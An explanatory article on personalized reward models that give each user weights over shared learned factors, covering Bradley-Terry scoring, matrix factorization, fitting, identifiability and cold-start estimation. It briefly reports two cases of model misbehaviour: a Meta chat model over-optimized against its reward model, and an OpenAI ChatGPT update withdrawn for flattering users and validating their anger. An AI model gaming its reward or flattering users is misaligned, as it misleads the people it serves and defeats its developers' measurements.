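# Personalized reward models built from shared latent factors, and their risks for users

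## Reward models, and why one average score fails some users

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score meant to track how much people would prefer that reply. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models on human choices and use the scores to shape what the assistant writes. They usually use one reward model for all users. A personalized reward model instead predicts which replies a particular user will prefer. In 2025, three research groups (at Google DeepMind, at Meta with the University of Washington, and at MIT with Boston University) published nearly the same design for one. It uses matrix factorization, a technique from film recommendation. The model learns a few scoring functions shared by all users, and each user has a short list of weights for how much they value each function.

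### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator, or sometimes an ordinary user, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The two replies and the recorded choice form a preference pair.

Turning such choices into scores takes a rule that connects the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is then

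P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number, here the gap between two replies' scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. As Bose, Xiong and colleagues describe in *LoRe* (2025), training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all the recorded pairs. A pair the model ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to that sum, while a pair it ranks wrongly adds roughly the gap between the two scores.

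Developers use these scores to shape the assistant's replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The language model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the model more likely to produce highly rated replies. When the signals come from people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another method, best-of-N, generates N replies and returns the one with the highest score, without updating the language model. Some developers combine the two. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta generated several candidate replies to real users' prompts, kept the top-scoring one if it cleared a threshold, and trained the next version of its chat model on the replies it kept.

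### When people disagree

A pooled reward model learns from everyone's choices with no record of who chose what, so the probability it estimates is a population average, which can describe almost nobody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. A subjective question has two possible replies, and 51% of people prefer one while 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's reply, which leaves 49% of users dissatisfied every time, or alternate in proportion to the votes, which leaves every user dissatisfied about half the time. Alternating spreads the dissatisfaction more evenly but doesn't reduce it, since the average share of satisfied users falls from 51% to just over 50%.

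The pooled score also doesn't show why the vote was close. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51% preference corresponds to a score gap of just 0.04, whether users form two camps with firm and opposite tastes or are all nearly indifferent. Which reply a user gets hardly matters if everyone is nearly indifferent, but it matters a great deal if there are two firm camps. Best-of-N on the pooled score will then give the same camp its preferred reply every time.

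Barreto and colleagues turn the example into a general result by treating the choice as a game. Let z be the chance that a given user prefers the first reply, and let E stand for the average over users. A player who must pick a reply before learning who the user is can do no better than back the majority, and satisfies the user with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who learns the user's identity first picks whichever reply that user leans towards, and succeeds with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The two are related by

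E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

Choosing a reply after learning who the user is does at least as well on average as choosing before, because the majority's reply is still available. The gain depends on how users disagree. If 51% of users always prefer one reply and 49% always prefer the other, knowing the user raises the success rate from 51% to 100%. If every user prefers the same reply 51% of the time, knowing the user doesn't raise the success rate at all. The same is true of any population in which all users lean the same way, however strongly each one leans.

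The inequality depends on the player knowing z exactly. A real system has to estimate z from a few answers, and a bad estimate can leave a user worse off than the majority's reply would have. Barreto and colleagues also warn that where people agree, distinguishing between them brings no benefit, and a model that does so will generally need more data to reach the same accuracy.

They also measured the effect of disagreement directly, on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. As they made the users' tastes more varied, the pooled model's predictions got worse, while a personalized model with at least 32 learned scoring functions lost almost no accuracy. The result is clear, but the setup favored the personalized model, because each simulated user's taste was defined as a weighted sum of properties, which is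 the form that model is built to find. Real people's tastes may not fit that form as well.

Training a separate reward model for each person, the obvious remedy, requires too much data from each of them. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), it usually takes thousands of data points per user. Any practical method therefore has to use data from other users to help model each one.

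### From film ratings to replies

Recommender systems faced the same shortage long before chatbots did. For a public contest that began in 2006, the DVD rental company Netflix released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have about 8.5 billion cells, and about 99% of them would be empty.

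*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains matrix factorization, the approach that came to dominate the contest. The method approximates the large table as the product of two small ones, with one short list of numbers for each user and another for each film. Koren and colleagues mention lists of 20 to 100 numbers. With 50 numbers per list, the two small tables hold about 26 million numbers, compared with 8.5 billion cells in the large table.

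Suppose each film has a list of two numbers. The first runs from −1 for films aimed at women to +1 for films aimed at men, and the second from −1 for serious films to +1 for escapist ones. Each user also has a list of two numbers, which measure how much that user likes each quality. The predicted rating, relative to the film's average, is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The films and the user Gus below come from Koren and colleagues' illustration; Mia and all the numbers are invented.

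| | *Dumb and Dumber* (1, 1) | *The Color Purple* (−1, −1) | *Braveheart* (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus (1, 1) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Mia (?, ?) | −1 | not rated | +1 |

Gus should love the first film, hate the second and find the third about average. Mia is new and has rated only two films, but the films' numbers are already known, so two ratings are enough to calculate her weights. If her weights are w₁ and w₂, then w₁ + w₂ = −1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1. This means she doesn't care whom a film is aimed at and likes serious films. Her predicted rating for *The Color Purple*, which she has never rated, is 0 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) = +1.

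In a real system, the algorithm finds both the qualities and the films' numbers from the ratings, and people try to interpret the qualities afterwards. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end of the leading factor and serious stories with strong female leads at the other. The next factor ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

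The designs of 2025 keep this algebra and change what goes into the table. Films become replies, and star ratings become choices between two replies. The numbers that describe a reply are its scores on the shared factors, written φ(x, y), and the user's list is the vector of user weights, w. The user's score for a reply is w·φ(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry formula converts scores into a predicted choice:

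P(this user prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(w·φ(x, y₁) − w·φ(x, y₂)).

If Mia's figures described replies, she would give +1 to a reply like *The Color Purple* and −1 to one like *Dumb and Dumber*. The gap is 2, so the model would predict about an 88% chance that she chooses the first, without having seen her compare them. Comparisons are also slightly more convenient than star ratings. Koren and colleagues had to correct for harsh raters, such as a hypothetical Joe who rates everything 0.3 stars below average. In a comparison, Joe's harshness lowers both replies' scores equally, so it cancels out.

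Shenfeld and colleagues draw the table explicitly, with a row for each user, a column for each pair of replies, and a 1 or a 0 wherever a user made a choice. Filling in the empty cells requires estimating w and φ together, which is much harder than finding Mia's w when φ is already known.

### Where the comparison with films breaks down

Netflix could give every film its own list of numbers because it had a catalogue of films, but there is no catalogue of possible replies. Bose and colleagues calculate that a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words) could face V^K different texts of K tokens. At the low end of their figures, 32,000 tokens and a length of 2,048, that number has more than 9,000 digits. The shared factors therefore have to be functions of the text. A neural network computes φ from the words of the prompt and the reply, and can do so for a reply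 that nobody has read before.

A reward model has to score replies it has never seen, because nearly every reply is new. In the Netflix data, each film had close to 6,000 ratings on average, so customers could be compared through the films they had both rated. A reply in a private chat normally has one reader, so users of an assistant have to be compared through different texts that the network treats as similar. If the network is poor at recognizing which texts are alike in the ways that matter to people, those comparisons and any scores based on them will be poor too.

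The more troubling difference is that a recommender picks from films that already exist, while an assistant writes new text. If a recommender overrates a film, a customer sits through a bad film. But a developer can train an assistant to write whatever earns a high score, including text that earns one by mistake. Meta ran into this with the twelfth version of the chat model that Nie and colleagues describe. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, a win rate well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On a separate set of internal prompts, the win rate was only 43.7%. In a live test, engagement among people who used the product dropped by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had optimized the model so far that the reward model's scores were unreliable, and afterwards kept the win rate below 65%.

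Meta's pooled reward model was trained on far more comparisons than any single user will ever provide. A personal score can fail in the same way, and its personal part is based on a handful of answers.

### What deployed assistants are known to do

Most of what companies call personalization is instead done in context, by putting a user's profile, instructions or past choices into the prompt as text without changing the model. Some reward models also work this way. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025) describes one that bases its scores on a written summary of the user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of personalized reward models, puts such methods in a different class from those that fit parameters to each user. Anyone can read a sentence in a stored profile and correct it, but most users could not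 dispute a weight of −0.7 on an unnamed factor, even though Barreto and colleagues expect a weighted sum to be fairly easy to interpret.

ChatGPT's documented personalization features are either in-context or set by hand. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes two, custom instructions and memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The closest feature to user weights is a group of settings, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, that let a user ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Users choose these settings themselves, and the description doesn't mention OpenAI estimating them from users' choices between replies.

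Google gives a similar account of Personal Intelligence, a beta feature of its Gemini assistant, which checks whether a user's instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with an answer. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds that the company trains on prompts and responses after filtering or obscuring personal data. For example, Google wants to train the model to look up a licence plate number rather than memorize it.

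These products do use reward models, which are pooled across users as far as the public record shows. Nie and colleagues document Bradley-Terry reward models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and describe no weights for individual users. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of a single model for everyone. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI also records which of two replies people prefer in side-by-side tests. These preferences could be used to estimate weights for individual users, but OpenAI describes using them only in aggregate.

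None of these documents mentions a vector of weights learned from one person's choices, and in 2025 Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the model that doesn't adapt to users "today's prevailing practice". Part of the reason may be that people leave long chat histories but few labelled comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could test methods of this type on only one of its families of datasets, because users in the others had histories but no recorded preferences. Companies disclose only part of how they train and run their assistants, so one may be using the method without saying so, but for now the evidence about it comes from experiments.

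## Learning shared factors from many users' choices

A developer who starts with recorded choices must use them to estimate the shared factors and the user weights together. The three research groups do this in similar ways. Barreto and colleagues call their design a reward-feature model (RFM), Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF, and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe.

### The fitting procedure

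In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect preference pairs from many people, and store with each pair an identifier for the person who made the choice.
2. Choose the rank, which is the number of shared factors.
3. Give the factors and the user weights starting values.
4. Adjust both together to maximize the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the choices people actually made.
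5. While doing so, regularize: penalize large weights, so that a few odd answers don't produce an extreme profile.

The identifier, which a pooled reward model does without, can be an arbitrary number with no link to a name.

The predicted chance that user u prefers y₁ to y₂ is still σ(w_u·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]). Maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the same loss as for a pooled model, with each user's weights inserted. PReF adds a penalty:

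Σ_u Σ_(pairs judged by u) log(1 + e^(−w_u·[φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)])) + λ Σ_u ‖w_u‖²

Here ‖w_u‖² is the sum of the squares of a user's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. LoRe restricts the weights instead of penalizing them. It also divides each user's part of the loss by that user's number of pairs, so someone who made ten choices counts as much as someone who made a thousand. In PReF's sum, users who made more choices count for more.

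To compute φ, LoRe reuses an existing reward model. Just before its final layer, that model represents each prompt and reply as a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. LoRe leaves the embedding unchanged and replaces the final layer, which produced one score, with a layer that produces several. With eight factors and 643 users, training sets only about 38,000 numbers: 8 × 4,096 for the factors and 8 × 643 for the weights. RFM also replaces the final layer, but Barreto and colleagues retrain the rest of the network, a language model with two billion parameters, as well. This lets the factors capture distinctions that the original embedding blurs, but it takes much more computation.

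### An example with two users

Suppose there are two factors, detail and warmth. Reply y₁ scores one point higher than y₂ on detail and one point lower on warmth, so the factor difference φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) is (1, −1). User A cares mostly about detail, with weights (2, 0.5), while User B cares mostly about warmth, with weights (0.5, 2).

- User A: 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82.
- User B: 0.5 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5, and σ(−1.5) = 0.18.

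A pooled model averages the two users' choices, predicts that y₁ will be chosen 50% of the time, and gives both replies the same score. If y₁ were instead one point better on both detail and warmth, each user would choose it 92% of the time, and the pooled model would also predict 92% without any information about who was asking.

The example also shows how a model with separate weights for A and B can learn from their disagreements. Say A picks y₁ and B picks y₂. In the pooled model, A's choice raises the score gap and B's lowers it by the same amount, so the two cancel out. In the factor model, each choice shifts the factor difference along the chooser's own weights, in proportion to how surprising the choice was. A's choice adds 0.18 × (2, 0.5) and B's subtracts 0.18 × (0.5, 2). The sum is (0.27, −0.27), so y₁ moves further up on detail and further down on warmth.

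### Why the starting values matter

When the factors are fixed, finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so moving downhill from any starting point leads to the best fit. The loss is no longer convex when the weights and factors are estimated together, because the prediction depends on their product.

The joint loss isn't convex, and training can end at different solutions depending on where it starts. An example with one user, one factor and one pair shows the lack of convexity. A weight of 1 and a factor difference of 1 give a score gap of 1, and so do a weight of −1 and a difference of −1. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are 0 and the model predicts 50%, which fits worse. If the loss were convex, the halfway point would fit at least as well as the two solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues report many local minima, including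 degenerate solutions in which the user weights carry no useful information.

PReF's remedy has two steps. First, it applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique that rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first, to the table A of users and reply pairs. Each pattern is one list of numbers for the users multiplied by one list for the pairs. If the rank is six, PReF keeps the six strongest patterns. This gives A ≈ UΣVᵀ, where UΣ^½ holds the starting user weights and Σ^½Vᵀ holds the starting factor differences. Second, the network learns to reproduce those differences from the text of the replies.

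The result is only a rough starting point, because the table holds choices rather than probabilities. Applying the inverse of the logistic function to the true probabilities would give a table that factorizes exactly into weights and factor differences. But for a user who would pick y₁ 82% of the time, the table records only a 1 or a 0. PReF's other step therefore adjusts the network and the weights together to maximize the penalized likelihood. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models from different random seeds and found that results varied much more when training started from random weights than when it started from the decomposition, especially for new users. Results also varied more without the penalty.

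Other groups do not use the decomposition. Barreto and colleagues started from a pretrained language model and trained with plain gradient descent. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the idea to image generation, alternates between fitting the weights with the factors fixed and updating the factors with the weights fixed. This makes each round of weight-fitting easy, but the full procedure can still settle on a poor solution.

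The same work splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalizes the deviation, so the penalty pulls the weights of a user with few answers towards the average user's instead of towards zero. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same split for text. They compared their penalized model with LoRe on 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. LoRe ranked 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs, while the penalized model ranked 72.5% of the training pairs and 67% of the test pairs correctly. LoRe had largely memorized its training pairs. It did better on the test pairs when it used a single factor, which leaves little room for memorizing.

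### Factors have no fixed meaning

The names "detail" and "warmth" in the example are a convenience. The data can't establish that these are the two factors, because other pairs of factors predict every choice equally well. Take two new factors, the sum of detail and warmth and the difference between them:

| | Detail and warmth | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Factor difference between y₁ and y₂ | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
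| User A's weights | (2, 0.5) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| User B's weights | (0.5, 2) | (1.25, −0.75) |
| Score gap for A | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score gap for B | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the left-hand description, A and B like the same two things to different degrees, while in the right-hand one they agree completely about the sum and hold opposite views about the difference. Both descriptions predict the same choices for A and B, so no amount of data on their choices could distinguish the two.

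The general statement is that for any invertible matrix R,

w·φ = (R⁻ᵀw)·(Rφ).

Applying R to the factors and its inverse to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. PReF's penalty favours small weights, which rules out some versions of the factors and weights, but rotating both together doesn't change the size of the weights. Eldagla and colleagues point out that, with unrestricted weights, a single factor's similarity to a concept such as "helpfulness" can take any value without changing any prediction. They analyze only quantities that R can't affect, such as a user's complete scoring function.

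Researchers therefore name the factors after training. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the main directions along which the learned scores varied, took the replies at the two ends of each direction, and asked GPT-4 what distinguished them. The answers included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The test was favourable because the users were simulated, and the researchers had built the users' tastes from seven such contrasts, including formality and length.

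Labels obtained with a language model may also depend on which model the researchers use. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical prompts to write contrasting texts for six concepts, then used each model's texts to find a direction for each concept in the embedding. The two models' directions had an average similarity of only 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For "repetition", the directions were opposite, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection.

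A factor may not describe a taste, because fitting finds whatever separates chosen replies from rejected ones. Eldagla and colleagues discovered a formatting error in LoRe's released code that wrapped each rejected reply in brackets and quotation marks, but not the chosen one. All the factors converged on detecting the brackets. The held-back pairs had the same flaw, so the error inflated the accuracy measured on them.

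### How many factors

More factors can describe finer differences between people, but each one adds a weight to estimate for every user. With as many factors as training users, each user could have their own factor, and nothing learned from one person would help with another. Barreto and colleagues warn that an oversized model can turn into a set of independent reward models this way.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the trade-off on a version of PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. With 40 answers from each new user, adding factors helped up to about six, with diminishing returns after that. The strength of the patterns in the choice table also levelled off at roughly six, so a developer might be able to choose a suitable rank from the decomposition before training anything. But the choices in this version of PRISM were made by a language model playing the participants,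 and real participants may differ in more or fewer ways.

Bose and colleagues try ranks from 2 to 50 and keep the one that best predicts choices held back from training. Ranks of 32 or more worked best in Barreto and colleagues' simulations. The right rank evidently depends on the population and on how many answers each user will give.

### Weights that can't be negative

The designs differ most in which user weights they allow. PReF and RFM allow any number, positive or negative. LoRe requires weights that are zero or more and add up to one, so every user's score is a weighted average of the shared factors.

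This makes LoRe's weights easy to read as proportions, but it limits how users can disagree. Suppose replies y₁ and y₂ differ only on warmth, and y₁ is one point warmer. Each user's score gap between the two equals their weight on warmth, which is never negative, so the model can't represent anyone who prefers the colder reply. To represent that preference, it needs another factor, or a combination of other factors, that scores colder replies higher.

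Eldagla and colleagues show the effect on 60 simulated users with known and often opposite tastes. With one factor, LoRe gave all users the same ranking and predicted 51% of their choices, which is about chance. A model with free weights predicted 89% with one factor, because a negative weight reverses the factor's ranking. With two factors, LoRe also predicted 89%. If one factor is v and the other is −v, a user with weights a and 1 − a has the score (2a − 1)v, which ranges from full agreement with v to full opposition.

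Under this restriction, representing every taste and its opposite takes, in principle, only one more factor than the free-weight model needs. On a plane, for example, three factors spaced evenly around a circle can be mixed to point in any direction, where free weights would need two. But the model has to learn such an arrangement, and it will do so only if the training users include people with opposite tastes. The restriction also rules out some of the equivalent descriptions that make factors hard to interpret, such as the one that gives User B a weight of −0.75 in the table above, though more than one description usually remains.

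### Ideal points, principal components and adapters

PAL, a design from 2024, starts from a theory of preference that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. In this theory, each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies nearest to it. In PAL's main variant, as Bose and colleagues describe it, a user's ideal point is a mixture of several prototype points, again with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The theory suits people who prefer a moderate amount of something. Someone who wants about 200 words will be unhappy with 50 and with 500, whereas a positive weight on length would always favour the longer reply.

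Ideal points look like a departure from shared factors, but a line of algebra connects them. If f is a reply's position and z is the user's ideal point, then the closeness score is

−‖f − z‖² = −‖f‖² + 2z·f − ‖z‖².

The last term is the same for both replies, so it cancels in a comparison. The remaining terms form a weighted sum in which the coordinates of f have weights 2z and one extra factor, −‖f‖², has a weight of 1 for every user. An ideal-point model is therefore a factor model with one additional factor, and PReF or RFM can represent a preference for a moderate amount of a trait if the network learns that factor. Bose and colleagues show that PAL's other variant, in which the ideal point changes with the prompt, is a special case of their own equation. PAL's limitation comes from its prototypes. Barreto and colleagues note that it can't represent a user whose ideal point falls outside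 the region the prototypes enclose.

A more radical shortcut uses no user identifiers. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 ordinary preference pairs and subtracted the rejected reply's embedding from the chosen reply's. They then computed the principal components of these differences, the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary most. Each component serves as a factor, and they call the result Decomposed Reward Models. Once the embeddings exist, the factors need no further training. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so both a component and its negative are candidate tastes.

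The theoretical case for using principal components as preference directions is weak. Luo and colleagues argue that, when scores are small, the best-fitting preference direction is approximately a principal component. But their approximation selects the component along which replies differ least, while the method gives the highest rank to those along which replies differ most. Also, swapping the chosen and rejected replies in every pair would not change the components. They describe how two replies to the same prompt tend to differ, but finding out whether people care about those differences requires a user's own answers.

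Such directions can still be useful. With five examples to set the weights, 100 components predicted preferences on matters such as humour and scientific rigour with 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for a single trained score. However, 100 random directions reached 85%, so much of the gain came from having many scores to combine. The "users" in this test were categories of preference, not people. But when Barreto and colleagues reweighted the internal features of a pooled reward model for each of 500 simulated users, using ten answers per user, the result was no better than the pooled model. RFM, whose factors came from data with identifiers, did clearly better.

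*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) puts the personal part inside the network, in a low-rank adapter, instead of at the network's end. A low-rank adapter is a small correction to one of a network's large weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the matrix itself. Users share part of the adapter, and each user has a separate version of the rest. This design is more flexible than LoRe or PReF because users' scoring functions don't have to be weighted sums of a fixed set of scores, but fitting a user is no longer a simple logistic regression over a handful of weights.

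### Many raters or many answers

All the designs that learn from identified users face a question about data collection: with a budget for a fixed number of choices, is it better to ask many people a little or a few people a lot? Barreto and colleagues answer it with a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can lie from its average loss over the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs, and a loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds for any given model with probability at least 1 − δ:

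|population loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same rater, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Only V_within is divided by n, the number of answers per rater, so collecting more answers from each rater shrinks that term toward zero but doesn't reduce the V_between term. For example, a thousand more answers from the same 20 people would not show how a 21st person differs from them. Only increasing m, the number of raters, reduces the effect of V_between.

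Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Let V_within be 0.04, V_between 0.01 and the confidence level 95%.

| Raters (m) | Answers each (n) | Total answers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.148 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.014 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers from the same people barely changes the bound, but spreading the original 2,000 answers over 2,000 people cuts it by about 90%. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, predictions for unseen users also improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100.

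For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one answer from each rater, but it limits only the gap between training loss and population loss, not how low either loss can go. To learn shared factors, such as that people who like detail also tend to like formality, a developer needs several answers from the same person. If nobody answers twice, the identifiers carry no information, and the data is the same as a pooled model's.

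PReF also needs many people to judge the same pair, because its choice table is useful only if the columns contain more than one entry. Shenfeld and colleagues write that most available datasets lack this overlap, which leaves the problem ill-posed. If A chose a detailed reply about tax and B chose a warm reply about grief, the difference may come from their tastes or from their questions. LoRe and RFM rely on a network that recognizes similar texts, which can partly make up for missing overlap, but overlap removes the ambiguity directly. Eldagla and colleagues had all their simulated users judge one common pool of replies for a related reason. If each user saw only replies written for that user, a single score could predict every choice from whom the reply was written for.

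A dataset can have both many raters and overlap in the pairs they judge, but for a fixed number of judgments, more overlap means fewer different texts. Shenfeld and colleagues collected 50 simulated judgments for each of roughly 2,200 pairs, about 110,000 in all. Without overlap, the same number of judgments would have covered about 110,000 pairs and given the network far more varied text to learn from.

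### Three datasets and their users

Most tests of these models use three datasets, in which only some of the users are real: PRISM, PersonalLLM and TL;DR, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same three to test a later factor model, which estimates a range of plausible weights for each user.

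| Dataset | Who made the choices | Data for learning the factors |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real participants from 75 countries | 643 users with about 4 pairs each (LoRe) |
| PRISM, as modified for PReF | GPT-4o, playing PRISM's participants | About 110,000 choices, 50 per pair, before a share is set aside for testing |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, built from ten reward models | 1,000 users with 45 pairs each (LoRe) |
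| TL;DR | Real workers | 20 workers with 100 or 150 pairs each (LoRe) |

PRISM records 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants wrote their own prompts and hardly ever judged the same replies, so PReF could not use their original choices. Shenfeld and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to simulate each participant's choices from their profile (values, demographics and stated preferences). A result "on PRISM" can therefore be about either people's actual choices or a language model's predictions of those choices.

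PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts with eight replies each, and every reply has been scored by ten existing reward models. Bose and colleagues simulated each user by drawing ten random non-negative weights that sum to one and using them to combine the ten scores. The users' tastes therefore have exactly the form that the model assumes, as in Barreto and colleagues' simulations. The pairs are also unusually easy, since each compares the simulated user's highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. Barreto and colleagues used the reward models themselves as users. These models agreed so often that the researchers dropped every example on which two or fewer disagreed with the rest.

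Unlike PRISM, TL;DR has few workers with many judgments each. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 judgments, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that they average about 3,750 pairs each. That is enough to estimate any one worker's taste, but half of the workers are held out as unseen users for testing, so the factors are learned from only 20 people. Barreto and colleagues' bound implies that collecting more summaries would not make up for having so few people.

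PRISM covers many people but has few answers from each, and it's an open question whether that is enough to learn factors from. Eldagla and colleagues found that giving users their own weights brought no reliable gain on PRISM's real choices. When they added an artificial split into two opposed groups to the same data, their method recovered it, so PRISM is large enough to reveal a strong, simple division of taste. Its users may still differ in weaker or more complicated ways that the method missed.

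## Estimating a new user's weights from a few answers

Training produces weights only for the people whose choices went into it, so the developer must estimate a new user's weights from whatever that person does first. Recommender researchers call this the cold-start problem. According to *Representation Learning for cold-start* (2014), ordinary matrix factorization also often requires retraining the whole system to add a new user, which is slow and makes the system's behaviour unstable. Reward models with shared factors avoid the retraining because the developer can freeze the factors and fit only the new user's short list of weights. They still need the user's answers, and few people will complete a long questionnaire before using a chatbot.

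### What recommender systems tried

The simplest approach is to treat a new user as average and recommend whatever most people like. This takes no effort from the user and works for people with ordinary tastes, but everyone else gets the majority's choices until they have provided enough evidence of their own preferences.

Demographic data can narrow the guess. In 2014, Sedhain, Sanner and colleagues studied online shoppers who had bought nothing yet but had shared their age, gender and location, or their Facebook friends and page likes. The user gives up some privacy, and the system's guess is about a group rather than a person. Rashid, Albert and colleagues pointed out in *Getting to Know You* (2002) that recommenders assume a person's preferences predict that person's other preferences better than such attributes do. Poddar, Wan and colleagues took the same view of reward models in *Personalizing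 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Their method, VPL, uses a few of the user's choices and no personal information.

The choices a system asks a new user to make affect how much it learns. Rashid and colleagues compared ways of picking films for newcomers to rate on MovieLens, a film recommender, using past data from 7,335 users and a live test with more than 300 new ones. Popular films are easy to rate because most people have seen them. But if nearly everyone likes *Titanic*, the system learns little when one more person likes it. Divisive films are more informative. The researchers measured divisiveness by entropy, which is highest when a film's ratings are spread evenly over the scale. In a pilot, asking about the most divisive films proved unusable because two people each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they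 could rate.

One compromise was to multiply popularity by entropy. Another was to look for films the user had probably seen, based on the ones they had already rated. The second method saves effort but collects few dislikes, because people tend to like the films they have seen.

Chat assistants remove one of these obstacles, because a user can judge two replies without having seen either before. A developer can therefore ask about divisive pairs straight away. But reading two replies takes longer than clicking on a star, and even rating films was too much effort for some users. GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, describes the site's old sign-up procedure in *onboarding new users in recommender systems*. Newcomers had to rate 15 films, which usually took more than five minutes, and some gave up before reaching the home page. In *recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*,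 the group admitted that it didn't know whether ten ratings, five or none would have served people better.

Wikipedia researchers planned to learn more from each answer by having new editors choose between whole lists of articles, according to The Signpost (2019), the site's community newspaper. The lists had to be distinct enough for the choice to show an editor's interests.

An adaptive interview needs fewer questions because it chooses each one based on the answers so far. Recommender researchers have built such interviews as decision trees. Each branching point has a question and a profile of the users who reach it, and the profile becomes more specific with each answer. But with three possible answers (like, dislike and don't know), six questions lead to 729 endpoints, which leaves few training users at each one. A mistaken first answer also sends the user down the wrong branch for the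 rest of the interview. A model with shared factors doesn't need a tree because it can compute a useful next question from any set of answers.

### Five answers and one weight

With φ frozen, only the logistic regression for the user's weights remains. Write d for a pair's factor difference, φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected). PReF looks for the weights w that maximize

Σ log σ(w·d) − (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the pairs the user has judged. Shenfeld and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign, which must be a slip. Developers maximize this expression, and with a plus sign it would grow without limit as the weights grew.

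Suppose there is one factor, warmth, and the user judges five pairs in which one reply is exactly one point warmer than the other. The user picks the warmer reply four times. With λ = 1, the expression becomes

4 log σ(w) + log σ(−w) − w²/2.

The penalized log-likelihood peaks where 4 − 5σ(w) = w, which gives w ≈ 0.68. The model therefore predicts that this user will choose the warmer reply 66% of the time, though the user chose it in four of the five answers, or 80%. The penalty causes the whole difference by pulling w toward zero, which would mean no preference, and its effect is large because there are only five answers.

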